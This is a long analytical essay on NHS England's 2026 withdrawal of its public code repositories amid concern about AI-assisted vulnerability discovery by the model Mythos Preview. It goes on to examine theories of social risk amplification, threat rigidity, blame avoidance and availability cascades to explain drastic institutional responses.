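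The latest count comes from the FSFE's *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026), which reported on 23 November that at least 152 repositories in four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the beginning of September. About a third of those organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. The missing repositories included code for vaccinations and screening, primary care services, health statistics and the standards that let medical systems exchange data. Näder saw no sign that NHS England had reversed its policy.

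A rough calculation suggests that the figure of 850 is too high or covers other accounts. Suppose the tracker's 1,287 repositories were those still public at the end of May. If 200 had closed by then, NHS England started with about 1,490. A third of that is about 500, and it could easily have closed that many by November. If 850 had closed, it started with about 2,140, and a third of that is about 710, fewer than the 850 supposedly closed in the first few weeks. The comparison is loose because the FSFE counted four organisations and the tracker nine.

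How many of these closures SDLC-8 caused is less clear. Näder links to a list of deleted government repositories kept by a volunteer known as Jonty. *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) describes them as "flotsam and jetsam" rather than state secrets. They include a good deal of climate code from the Met Office, the national weather service, which is not part of the NHS. So some government code disappears without any order from NHS England, and some of the missing repositories may only have moved.

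NHS England was also shrinking and moving into the Department of Health and Social Care. Its *Statistical publications consultation* (2026), dated 9 September, proposed publishing fewer statistics as a result, which may explain some of the missing statistical code. The counts are good evidence that withdrawals continued long after GDS gave its advice, but weaker evidence of why each one happened.

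Other parts of government did the opposite. In September the housing ministry made the code open source for a year-old system that manages data for Homes for Ukraine, a refugee scheme. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*, admitted that working in public can be daunting because everyone can see the mistakes, but said other public bodies could save money by reusing the software.

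### The argument for closing the code

NHS England has given its reasons only in fragments, but the order, the spokesperson's statement and a leaked remark by a senior figure together form an argument. AI models can now search code for weaknesses on a scale that human attackers never could, so public code helps attackers more than it used to, and closing it removes that help. A temporary closure therefore makes sense while the organisation studies the danger. This argument depends on the closure having few drawbacks, which NHS England has not explicitly claimed.

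GDS accepts that AI has increased the risk. It cited the AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview and told departments to expect attackers to exploit flaws sooner after they are discovered. It added that defenders can use the same tools on their own code, which is true but only helps organisations with enough staff to act on the results.

A guest piece for OpenSSF cited a July finding by the AI Security Institute that models anyone can download had reached the level of leading models released four or five months earlier. It concluded that a closure based on one model's abilities would be out of date within a single release cycle. That doesn't quite follow, because if many more people are about to get capable models, the threat NHS England feared is growing, even though the leading models in that comparison were weaker than Mythos Preview. The finding does weaken the claim that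 the closure would be temporary. The senior figure had said it would last "until we're on top of that risk", but if the risk grows with each release, there is no obvious point at which to declare it under control.

GDS again partly supports NHS England's case, accepting that published code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, perhaps more so with AI. It says this applies especially where maintenance is poor and repairs are slow. Some critics disagree. Eden wrote that AI tools are just as effective against closed software, and the FSFE said that making repositories private does not protect NHS systems. GDS's position is more believable, because someone who can read the code as well as probe the running service has less to guess.

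GDS gives too little evidence for the word "modestly". It attributes its view of what drives attacks to "user research" and offers no figures. Researchers could test the claim by having an AI model attack copies of several NHS services, with and without their source code, and comparing how often it succeeds. Neither GDS nor NHS England has published such a test. Until someone does, readers have to rely on the experience of GDS, which has argued for open code for years.

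The help also varies greatly between repositories. Eden says that most of the code NHS bodies publish consists of data sets, internal tools, guidance, research software and web-page designs, with nothing that could realistically lead to a security incident. Eden is a former insider who campaigns for open code, and so is well informed but partial, though anyone can check the claim against the surviving copies. If the claim is roughly right, NHS England could have sorted its repositories by risk and closed a small number. Instead, its order made closure the default for web-page templates and the code behind patient services alike, and gave each team a week to argue for an exception.

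Eden's other example is weaker. NHSX published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which millions of people installed, and Eden reports that this caused no security incidents. But the app was a prominent national project under intense scrutiny, years before Mythos, so its record is little evidence that a neglected public repository would be safe in 2026.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that closing the code stops it from helping attackers. GDS pointed out that people often copy popular repositories, and that researchers or attackers may already have copied obscure ones. In this case copies certainly exist, because Eden helped to back up every NHS repository before the closure, and List reports that Jonty kept copies of the deleted ones too. Campaigners helped to defeat the measure they were criticising, but an attacker interested in NHS systems could have made copies just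 as easily.

Closure does hide later work. Someone with a copy from April cannot read code that the NHS wrote in August, so the copies become less useful as the software changes. NHS England could fairly claim this as a benefit, but it grows slowly. In the first few weeks, the copies are almost up to date and closure hides very little. Closure therefore works best as a permanent policy, but NHS England did not present it as one.

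Harbuz's objection goes further because it concerns the flaws that apparently prompted the withdrawal. The summary of HSJ's report does not make entirely clear where they were. If they were in widely used third-party components, as "not unique to the NHS" suggests, closing NHS repositories left the faulty code public and hid, at most, which services used it. If they were in code written by the NHS, closing the repositories hid them only from people who had not already copied the code. In both cases, the services stayed vulnerable until someone fixed the flaws. GDS also warned that keeping a repository private can make those fixes feel less urgent.

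There are reasons to doubt that closure was a temporary precaution with few drawbacks. GDS said that closing everything creates problems of its own, since other departments can no longer reuse the code and fewer people examine it. It also warned that closure can become "a one-way door". Once a team works in private, its code diverges from the public version and takes more and more effort to make publishable. The housing ministry's refugee system shows that a team can open its code after a year in private, though Stevens was working in a ministry that expects its teams to publish. Eden points out that staff also have to assess every repository, and that tens of thousands of NHS web pages refer to these repositories. Nobody has measured how large these problems are. But by late November the temporary measure had lasted more than six months, and repositories were still disappearing.

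GDS also worried about precedent, because other departments can easily cite AI in the same general terms to justify closing their own code. Kimmich and John expect governments elsewhere to do the same, but they give no example of one that has.

NHS England had a reasonable case in late April for closing particular repositories for a few weeks while its engineers repaired known flaws. On the public evidence, closing all of its code indefinitely was an overreaction. The case against the general closure became stronger on 14 May, when GDS set out the objections and a narrower alternative. NHS England may have known of a danger that it could not describe in public.

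### Motives and missing documents

Eden guessed that a small group at NHS England had received a report of vulnerabilities found by Mythos and overreacted. Kimmich and John first attribute to Eden the view that non-technical managers were to blame, but later in their article they treat it as established. The limited evidence suggests otherwise. Under the order, exemption requests went to an engineering mailbox and an Engineering Board had the final say, and Eden attributes the leaked remark to "a senior technical person". Engineers may have made a poor decision, but nothing in the documents suggests that people who did not understand software overruled them.

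The motive may also be older than Mythos. In December 2025, a source working with NHS England told Digital Health News that the organisation had removed its open-source policy pages because of security concerns and because it did not believe it could maintain open-source software. This is weak evidence, since the source was anonymous and the spokesperson attributed the removal to a routine clean-up. If the source was right, Mythos gave NHS England an occasion to do what some of its staff already wanted. The underlying problem would then be a shortage of people to maintain the code, which closing the code does not solve.

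NHS England holds papers that could answer most of the open questions. Harbuz's report would show which software had the flaws and when NHS England learned of them. Any assessment written before 29 April would show whether officials considered closing only the riskiest repositories, and what they thought closure would achieve. The Engineering Board's records would show how many teams asked for exemptions and how many got them. Successive versions of the spreadsheet of public repositories mentioned in SDLC-8 could replace the outsiders' conflicting counts. Papers from after 14 May would show whether anyone reconsidered the order in light of the GDS guidance.

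Eden asked for an explanation in early May under the Freedom of Information Act, which normally gives public bodies 20 working days to reply. The request was still pending in September, according to a guest post for OpenSSF.

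## How warnings gain or lose force as they pass between institutions

Before NHS England issued its order on 29 April, government testers, journalists, ministers and a regulator had each retold the news about Mythos Preview and chosen what to leave out. The best-known account of how retelling changes a warning is the social amplification of risk framework, which Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. Rip's objection about the missing benchmark matters less here, because anyone can compare the documents to see what a retelling added or removed.

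Psychologists had found that people judge a hazard partly by whether they chose it, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could cause a catastrophe. In *The social amplification of risk: theoretical foundations and empirical applications*, Renn and colleagues (1992) argued that this work could not explain why people notice some of these features and ignore others, and that it left out society and culture by treating each person as processing information alone. The social amplification framework tries to account for both by following a warning from one person or institution to the next.

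### Stations, stages and layers

An amplification station is a person, group or institution that receives a risk message, alters it and passes it on. Kasperson and colleagues list scientists who assess the risk, institutions that manage it, the news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, circles of friends and coworkers, and public agencies. They took the metaphor from communications theory, where amplification includes both strengthening and weakening a signal. Writers on risk usually call the weakening attenuation.

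Institutions first select, reword and repeat a warning. People and institutions then work out what it means for them, decide how much it matters and act. An institution can change the message both when it takes it in and when it rewrites it for the next reader. The rewriting depends on the institution's rules, the writer's role and what readers are likely to want, so a minister's office and a news site will leave out different parts of the same evaluation.

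The response to a warning has its own consequences, such as new rules, lost sales, higher insurance premiums and damaged trust. Kasperson and colleagues call these ripple effects. People react to them in turn, which can spread them to other industries and countries.

A message has up to four layers. In an example from Kasperson and colleagues, the factual layer is that a plant emits a certain number of milligrams of a pollutant a day and that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured it. The inferential layer is the conclusion that the emission seriously threatens health. The value-related layer is a judgement against a standard, such as that the emission exceeds the allowed level. The symbolic layer consists of images that evoke strong feelings, such as "big business".

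The same categories apply to the news about Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's finding that the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts is factual. The claim that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems is an inference, and the claim that public services should not accept such a danger is a value judgement. The 27-year-old flaw and Anthropic's refusal to put the model on general sale work largely as symbols, though both also contain information.

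Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the single most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message, but they offered no measurements. One example is from spring 2026, when Pumfleet cited the old BSD flaw when Cal.com closed its source code, although the age of a flaw in an operating system is little evidence about the flaws in a scheduling tool.

People also tend to believe a factual statement more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources, whether or not it is accurate. A manager who read the ministers' letter, the Ofcom letter and the three news reports in April 2026 heard about the same set of tests from five sources.

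Public disputes between experts can also raise alarm. According to Kasperson and colleagues, such disputes make people doubt whether anyone understands the hazard, and are likely to increase concern among those who already fear it. Schneier's public attack on Anthropic's claims could therefore have worried some readers more than it reassured them. Kasperson and colleagues quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. If that is also true of managers, calming them with advice like the GDS guidance of 14 May is harder than alarming them.

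### Three Mile Island, radon and EDB

Kasperson and colleagues expected nobody to die from the radioactivity released at Three Mile Island in 1979. Yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation, strengthened opposition to nuclear power and reduced the use of reactors around the world. During the accident, a report spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and blow the head off the vessel. Heavy news coverage then helped shape how people understood the accident.

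Some of this reaction may have been sensible. Kasperson and colleagues use "signal value" to mean what an event suggests about future dangers. A train crash that kills many people has little signal value because people know roughly how trains fail, but a small accident in a poorly understood system can reveal that its operators do not have it under control. Kasperson and colleagues also describe amplification as a way for society to correct technical assessments that count deaths and leave out other losses. The AI Security Institute's tests harmed nobody, but they may be good evidence about the attacks that hospitals will face a year later, so a manager may be right to take them seriously.

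The effects of a fault often spread to people who had no part in it. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French cheesemakers celebrated their rivals' trouble until worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25 per cent.

A response can also change the risk that provoked it, as when nuclear operators shut down and restarted their reactors more often after Three Mile Island. Kasperson and colleagues also imagine protesters blocking a road to a waste site and causing an accident with a lorry carrying hazardous material. GDS warns of a similar effect when it says teams may feel less urgency about fixing private code. If that happened at NHS England, closing the code made its services less safe, but nobody outside the organisation has the repair records needed to check.

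The standard example of attenuation is radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. Kasperson and colleagues listed it with smoking, driving without a seat belt and carcinogenic moulds in peanut butter as well-documented hazards that interest the public too little. They did not regard attenuation as a defect in itself, since people could not cope if they gave every danger their full attention. They note the public's lack of interest in radon but do not trace which stations weakened the warning or how. Researchers still apply the framework to radon, most recently in *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a 2025 survey in Spain.

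Public concern shaped the EPA's assessment of ethylene dibromide (EDB), a pesticide used to fumigate soil and grain, before the agency informed the public about the risk. When the EPA acted on EDB in 1984, Americans were very worried about chemicals in their food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that people also breathed in significant amounts of EDB from leaded petrol. As a result, politicians, journalists and the public heard from the start about cancer from food and water, but not about EDB in the air.

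Testers of AI models make similar choices. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on an undefended network, so the results didn't show how the model would perform against a defended hospital. In this case, though, the institute published the limitation, so if readers missed it, it had been dropped later, as the warning was passed on.

### From a test result to an order

Kasperson and colleagues divided a station's work into seven steps and called the list a hypothesis. When Kasperson restated the framework in 2022 with a mostly different team, they cut the list to five steps by dropping peer consultation and merging intention with action. The steps are therefore best treated as places to look for changes in a message. The table applies the original seven to a public body that receives a capability announcement.

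| Step | What may happen at a public body | Evidence from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Staff read some of the material and pass on less | Documented: two official letters left out the undefended test network |
| Decoding | Readers put technical findings into their own words | Documented: officials called the same model both "substantially" and "incrementally" more capable |
| Drawing inferences | Staff extend the result to their own systems | Partly documented: NHS England's order gives reasons, but no threat model is public |
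| Attaching values | Managers decide which losses matter most | Conjecture: no public record shows how NHS England weighed secrecy against sharing code |
| Consulting peers | Managers compare their reading with that of colleagues | Conjecture: the internal discussions are not public |
| Forming an intention | Managers decide to tolerate the risk or reduce it | Partly documented: a leaked remark said closure would last "until we're on top of that risk" |
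| Acting | The organisation changes what it does | Documented: the order itself, and the repositories that disappeared |

A test result can be mistaken for a general threat when one institution filters out its details and another draws inferences from what remains. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model took over an undefended simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. An official shortens this to "the model can take over a company network", and a hospital manager concludes that it can take over the hospital's network. The official only summarised the result and the manager only applied the summary, but the manager's belief goes far beyond the test. The official letters of April 2026 prove that the filtering happened, though it is a guess that any particular manager then drew such a conclusion.

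Experiments support the general idea. The 2022 restatement by Kasperson and colleagues describes a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which chains of ten people passed on information about a risk. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and the chains ended up with different versions. Unlike participants in an experiment, an official can go back to the original evaluation, so a ministry can prevent this loss more easily and has less excuse for it.

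Some institutions make a warning less frightening when they pass it on. The Ofcom director's wording was milder than the ministers', and Help Net Security's article was more reassuring than the evaluation itself.

Filtering can remove a useful instruction from a warning. A colleague who forwarded only the opening of the ministers' letter, for example, would have passed on the alarm without the remedy. An instruction can also be lost when managers decide how to respond, because they may settle on one visible measure and treat the warning as dealt with. This may have happened to Harbuz's report of specific flaws at NHS England, but that is conjecture, because the organisation may have ordered repairs as well as closing its repositories.

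### What researchers have measured

The main early test of the framework used a database of 128 hazard events, most of them from the preceding ten years. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* (1989), the first report on it, compared the events' physical consequences, media coverage and public perception with their social and economic impacts. It concluded that amplification substantially shaped the size and nature of those impacts. It also found that amplification varied systematically with the hazards' characteristics, which argues against the view that journalists and the public can turn any trivial risk into a crisis.

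Comparing whole events in this way is useful because it can show that heavy coverage and large impacts go together after accounting for physical harm. It is much weaker evidence that the coverage caused the impacts, since journalists also report on impacts such as lawsuits, closures and falling sales. It cannot show how a single regulator or company interpreted a warning and reached a decision.

In the 2022 restatement, Kasperson and colleagues identified more than 50 research articles since 2003. Most concerned amplification, although the reviewers consider attenuation just as common. Many used media coverage as an indicator of public opinion, and the reviewers complain that researchers put more effort into measuring coverage than into finding out how it changes people's minds.

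Warnings do not always cause more alarm as they spread. In an experiment by Popovic and colleagues, people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and played it down when they passed it on. Hopfer and colleagues found that social media can strengthen a warning for one audience while weakening it for another. The effects of a warning may also outlast the news that caused them. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) describes research by Frewer and colleagues on genetically modified food. Perceived risk rose with a burst of media coverage and fell when the coverage faded, but people continued to see fewer benefits in the food for at least a year.

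The largest recent study, *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025), covers 271,854 articles that discussed risk in 17 American news outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Software sorted the articles into 32 topics, which the researchers grouped into seven categories. They then looked for "signal events", stories that produced abnormally heavy coverage on at least two days within a month, with at least 15 articles on each of those days. Earlier researchers had usually picked one scare and counted the articles about it, which makes nearly any scare look important.

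Only 14 events qualified as signal events, and they accounted for about 3 per cent of the articles, so most news about risk was routine. Coverage of these events lasted 40 days on average, ranging from 2 days for tensions with North Korea to 169 days for the effects of COVID-19 on sport and entertainment. Technology made up 6 per cent of the articles and included only one signal event, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Large data breaches at Target, Yahoo!, Equifax and Sony received only moderate coverage. If that pattern held after 2021, computer security seldom gets the kind of attention that Mythos Preview received in April 2026.

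Bryce and colleagues also found that one warning can crowd out others. During the pandemic, total risk coverage rose by 72 per cent, yet articles about women's health and the opioid crisis became less common. The researchers say they are the first to confirm this effect empirically. A hospital board discussing an alarming AI model might neglect older problems in the same way, but nobody has tested that.

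The study compares each story with other news about risk, so it partly avoids the benchmark problem of having to establish how much coverage a story deserved. For the same reason, it measures how much attention a story received but not whether that attention was excessive. Bryce and colleagues left out social media and local news, and they did not test whether the coverage affected anyone's perception of risk or any institution's decisions.

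Few studies have applied the framework to AI, and the recent ones are about individual users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) examines online posts about chatbots. The people posting checked their worries against what others were saying and added one consequence to another, from the decline of traditional websites to disputes over historical facts, until separate concerns looked like a threat to social order. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* describes an experiment on health advice from generative AI, which tests how people's attitudes depend on media coverage, information about the model's source, and whether the advice exceeds or falls short of their expectations. *The guarded engagement loop* uses the framework to discuss why people are cautious with generative AI. It cites a worldwide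 analysis of headlines about AI, in which most were neutral and negative ones outnumbered positive ones.

None of these three studies follows a warning from an AI company into a ministry, a bank or a hospital. The official letters and orders of 2026 would be good material for such a study, since many are public and cite the same few sources.

### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the framework can explain events only after they happen. Those who proposed it never claimed much more. In 1988 they called it "fledgling" and left it to "the test of time" to show whether a later theory could predict public reactions. The 2022 restatement still describes it as a conceptual framework, not a theory. Kasperson and colleagues reply that a framework can be useful without predicting anything, because it can organise evidence and suggest hypotheses for others to test.

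That is a fair defence of the framework as a tool, but it limits what a good fit can prove. Each station may strengthen or weaken a message, so the framework can fit almost any outcome. If NHS England had ignored Mythos Preview, the same seven steps would have described the neglect equally well, so their fit with NHS England's order is no evidence that they are right. Narrower claims that could turn out to be false are worth testing. A researcher could check, for instance, whether official letters omit the conditions of a test more often than its headline result.

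The 1988 paper named four features of information that affect amplification: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. According to the 2022 restatement, nobody examined these features more deeply until Ram and Webler did in a study of offshore wind farms published that year.

Another complaint is that a model of senders and receivers overlooks power and interest. In such a model, one party sends a message and others distort it, as though none of them had anything to gain. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged in 1988 that the source-receiver model had problems, but kept it as a useful simplification. Wardman and Lofstedt (2018), in *Anticipating or Accommodating to Public Concern?*, report the reply that people at every stage actively interpret what they receive. They add that researchers using the framework have long studied strategic intentions,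 world views and organisational norms.

This reply shows that the framework can include interests, but not that it explains them. Cantor and colleagues applied it to the American opioid crisis and found that it gave too little weight to economic incentives, which socioeconomic theory handled better. This gap matters in the 2026 cases. If some people at NHS England wanted to abandon open source before Mythos, a researcher who followed only the warning would miss the main cause of the order.

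Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, use the finding that each group thinks the others exaggerate to challenge the concept of social risk amplification. Their informants, discussing outbreaks of diseases that spread from animals to humans, accused others of "crying wolf", "scare-mongering" and "jumping on the bandwagon", though they sometimes found the behaviour excusable. Busby and Duckett conclude that amplification is something people attribute to one another to explain why they respond differently. On this view, Eden's claim that managers were overreacting is part of the dispute about NHS England, not a neutral description of it.

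The approach is useful in practice because it can account for people who respond to other people's responses. GDS, for example, wrote its guidance partly in reaction to reports that organisations were closing their code. But an accusation of exaggeration can also be true, regardless of who makes it or why. The ministers' letter did not mention the undefended network.

In 2022 Kasperson and colleagues treated this line of work as having answered the older criticism that the framework takes the experts' view as correct and everyone else's as distorted. But if amplification is only an attribution, the framework no longer explains why small risks cause great alarm, a puzzle that their restatement still presents. It is safer to use "amplified" to describe a change between two versions of a message than to judge someone's level of concern.

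### What the framework explains about institutions

Most of the research concerns the public, and according to the 2022 restatement, work on the framework has rarely focused on government actors. Studies of governments and companies have often found them responding to actual or expected public alarm.

In 1999 British ministers set up an expert group to examine whether radiation from mobile phones and masts was harmful. Tessa Jowell, the public health minister, said the aim was to "keep ahead of public anxiety". Although there was no firm evidence of harm, the group recommended a precautionary approach, with limits on exposure, tighter planning rules for masts and more research. The government accepted many of the recommendations. Critics said this frightened people who had not been worried before.

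Researchers disagree about what moved the government. The sociologist Adam Burgess argues that ministers acted from the top down. They had been badly shaken by the BSE crisis, in which an earlier government mishandled the danger from diseased cattle, and they mistook media stories for public opinion. Wardman and Lofstedt think this account gives citizens too little credit, arguing that residents protesting against one local mast, with help from politicians and journalists, had already made the issue a national one. Both explanations may be partly right, but Burgess's implies that ministers needed a better measure of public concern, while Wardman and Lofstedt's implies that the concern was real and ministers had reason to respond to it.

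Companies can also give way to public pressure. Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep sea, but agreed to dismantle it on land after Greenpeace mobilised an intense public outcry. Dismantling it on land was allegedly the worse option. Clahsen and colleagues compare such cases to what Dutch political scientists call the "risk regulation reflex", in which authorities impose measures far out of proportion to the direct harm because they face, or expect, a public reaction. The reflex poorly explains NHS England's order to hide its code, unless officials feared being blamed for a future breach. Nothing made public so far suggests that patients or newspapers were pressing NHS England to hide the code, and the public outcry that followed was against hiding it.

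Officials may also strengthen or weaken a message on purpose. Dow and Tuler studied the resilience officers of large American cities, who prepare them for the effects of climate change. These officers choose to make a message more alarming for an audience in denial and less alarming for one close to panic. The ministers who wrote to British businesses in April 2026 may have made a similar choice, since a letter that opened with Cyber Essentials would probably have gone unread in many boardrooms.

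Amplification is only one possible reason why two institutions respond differently. Clahsen and colleagues reviewed it alongside seven other approaches to explain why countries regulate the same environmental risks differently. Experts may interpret the evidence differently, or agree on the evidence and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Different coalitions may be dominant in different countries. Differing interpretations of the evidence could account for much of the dispute over NHS code, because GDS and NHS England could have read the same documents and still disagreed about how much published code helps attackers.

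The framework is therefore most useful for identifying which version of a warning an institution received and what that version had lost. It is far less useful for explaining why an institution chose a particular measure, since GDS accepted that the danger had grown and still recommended open code.

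## Why organisations choose drastic measures

Even an accurate warning can lead to a drastic order, so distortion as a warning is passed on is only part of the explanation. Researchers have also studied how managers behave under threat, what blame they fear, whom they copy and how repetition strengthens a belief. Managers may also simply use whatever controls they have. These explanations overlap considerably, and an outsider can tell them apart only where their predictions differ.

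### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to a threat in much the same way: they take in less information from fewer sources, a few people near the top take control, and everyone relies on the response they know best. Their theory predicts that an organisation alarmed by a capability announcement will issue an order from the centre, consult little and choose a familiar kind of control.

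The theory also predicts when this will not happen. Staw and colleagues expected a group to unite if it blamed an outsider for the threat and thought it could win. If members blamed their own organisation's failings, or expected to lose, they would argue more and their leaders would have less control. Unlike the other explanations, the theory therefore predicts that a hospital whose staff worry about foreign hackers will behave differently from one whose staff blame its neglected servers.

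Staw and colleagues built the theory from existing research, and much of their evidence about individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. They did not think rigidity was always harmful. Repeating what worked before is sensible when conditions have changed only a little, but dangerous when they have changed radically. Experts disagreed about how much conditions had changed in 2026. If Richard Horne of the NCSC was right that the new models had found no new kinds of attack, an organisation that usually patched quickly would come to little harm by falling back on that habit.

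Later tests have given mixed results. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* found that threats affected organisations as earlier work predicted, but opportunities did not. It also distinguished threat rigidity from prospect theory, which holds that people facing a loss often gamble to avoid it and so may try something new. George et al. (2006) combined the two theories to predict how decision-makers respond when their organisation's legitimacy is at stake.

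Experiments in a doctoral thesis by Laycock suggest that threat does not cause rigidity, at least in individuals. People under threat were less likely to stick with one choice and responded more to short-term rewards, but they also scored lower and took longer to improve. A manager who abandons a long-standing policy three weeks after an announcement may likewise be overreacting to the latest signal.

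NHS England's order could count as either a break with past practice or a return to it, because it reversed a policy of publishing code but did so by restricting access, an old habit in security. If the theory of threat rigidity fits both descriptions, it needs sharper limits. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had used the theory widely but developed it little, and had yet to clarify which threats make organisations rigid.

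### Blame avoidance and imitation

Blame avoidance means choosing the option that is easiest to defend afterwards rather than the one with the best expected result. The political scientist Christopher Hood argues that officials often shape policy, as well as their excuses, to limit the blame they might face. For example, an official who published a service's code looks careless if attackers break in, even if they never read the code, whereas an official who kept it private can say that the organisation took precautions. If officials decide this way, they will favour visible measures that burden people they do not answer to, and nobody will want to sign the order ending those measures.

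Organisations can also copy one another's drastic measures without fearing blame. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations unsure of what works copy others that seem successful or respectable. If imitation explains why organisations close their code, closures should spread among similar organisations whose managers know one another, including those with little to fear from attackers.

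The ban on mobile phones at British petrol stations shows how a drastic measure can start and then survive. According to Burgess (2007), in *Mobile Phones and Service Stations*, safety officials introduced it without any research when the first bulky phones appeared in the 1980s. After the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, the oil industry was trying to eliminate risk everywhere, and even disciplined office staff who did not hold the handrail on the stairs. Fuel companies kept the ban because playing down a danger might look irresponsible. Phone manufacturers then printed warnings in their manuals, apparently because they feared lawsuits. By 1999, an email about exploding phones was directing readers to those manuals for confirmation.

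BP's group fire adviser investigated the alleged incidents worldwide and concluded that static electricity from people's bodies had caused the fires. Officials later gave distraction as the main reason for the ban, and the oil companies kept it. Blame avoidance explains this well, because whoever lifted the ban would gain nothing and would be blamed for the next fire. The manufacturers' warnings are harder to classify, since they could reflect imitation, fear of lawsuits or both. The ban also inconvenienced people very little. A measure that seriously inconveniences people will probably meet opposition sooner, as NHS England's did within days.

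### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this can happen across a whole society. Somebody expresses a fear, others repeat it, and each repetition makes it easier to recall and so more believable. Some people join in because they assume the others know something, while others have private doubts but want to win approval or avoid criticism. Activists, companies and officials can start such a cascade on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that this sometimes does good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

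The main example is Love Canal, an old waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Houses and a school were later built there. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two. This narrow precaution made people demand a much broader one. Lois Gibbs, who led the residents, asked what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt those groups. Later that month the state agreed to move 239 families.

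Contrary evidence then made little difference. In 1980 a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents reached the press before other scientists had reviewed it. They later found it seriously flawed. A panel the governor set up endorsed none of the reports of serious harm. President Carter still ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

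Kuran and Sunstein cite several later studies that found no unusual health problems among the residents. Those results do not prove that officials were wrong to move people in 1978, when tests had found low levels of carcinogens in basements. The case is better evidence that public belief no longer depended on the tests. Kuran and Sunstein also acknowledge that they are using a memorable story to persuade readers of how persuasive such stories are.

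In a cascade, confidence should grow with the number of repetitions even when the number of independent tests stays the same, and some people may express more alarm in public than they feel in private. The many retellings of a single evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have started one. But the AI Security Institute had actually run the tests, and trusting better-informed people is often reasonable. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) notes that the availability heuristic can also lead to inaction, when no example of a risk comes to mind.

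### The nearest control

The simplest explanation is that managers use the controls they have. An engineering manager can make a repository private in minutes, but has to ask somebody else for the money to repair its software and may spend months recruiting. Kimmich and John, writing for OpenSSF, expect that decision-makers who hear mostly about AI's offensive capabilities will "keep reaching for the same lever". They add that closing code feels decisive but is not a security control. This slightly overstates the case, since GDS accepts that published code can help attackers a little.

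If this explanation is right, the choice of measure depends more on the decision-maker's job and budget than on how frightened they are. A head of purchasing who received the same warning might ban a supplier, and a head of communications might issue a statement. Researchers could test this by giving managers the same warning and offering only some of them an emergency repair fund. If those with the fund closed far less code, fear alone could not explain the closures.

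British supermarkets behave similarly. An industry expert quoted by Burgess said that when customers question an ingredient, supermarkets tend to "just get rid of it", because they cannot afford to lose shoppers to a competitor. The fear of losing customers makes them act, and they choose removal partly because it is easy, while changing customers' minds is slow and may fail.

### Mobile phones and public anxiety in Britain

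British newspapers had been linking mobile phones to illness for several years when the government ordered its inquiry. Burgess's *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution* traces the coverage to an April 1996 Sunday Times story that phones might "fry" the brain. Ministers also remembered BSE, the cattle disease. According to The Independent's *Lessons of the BSE blunder make scientists ultra-cautious*, scientists had advised that BSE probably posed no risk to people, and the government had told the public beef was safe, but in 1996 it had to admit the disease could infect humans.

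Burgess (2003) argues in *A precautionary tale* that politicians drew a selective lesson from experience, namely that reassuring the public about a small risk is disastrous. Burgess therefore attributes the pressure for precaution to ministers rather than the public.

Wardman and Lofstedt begin with a dispute over a phone mast in a North Yorkshire village. In October 1998 builders broke through a protected hedgerow beside Whinney Lane to put up the mast. Residents were angry about the damage and at the council, which would not hear their objections. They came across the alleged health risks of masts in an internet search. Some were not especially worried about the risks but thought they would make good "PR ammunition". The residents blocked the site with their cars, appeared on the BBC consumer programme *Watchdog* and won over their MP, Phil Willis.

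In January 1999 Willis raised the case in the House of Commons and asked for precaution to avoid "another BSE-type problem". The minister who replied promised new planning procedures and mentioned Whinney Lane. On 8 April, according to The Register's *Government seeks last word on cellphone health scares* (1999), Tessa Jowell, the public health minister, ordered the inquiry. She said there was no consistent evidence of a risk to health but that it would be wrong to ignore public concern. She later spoke of the need to "keep ahead of public anxiety".

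*Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), the report of the inquiry by the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, contains evidence for both accounts. About 25 million phones were in use, and the group took the rapid growth in sales as a sign that most people were not very worried. Ministers had received almost 600 letters from the public about phones and health in a year. The chairman wrote to all 659 members of the House of Commons, and only six replied with their constituents' concerns. Yet 79 per cent of the press and broadcast reports the group reviewed alleged harm. These figures support Burgess's account, since the media were more alarmed than most of the public.

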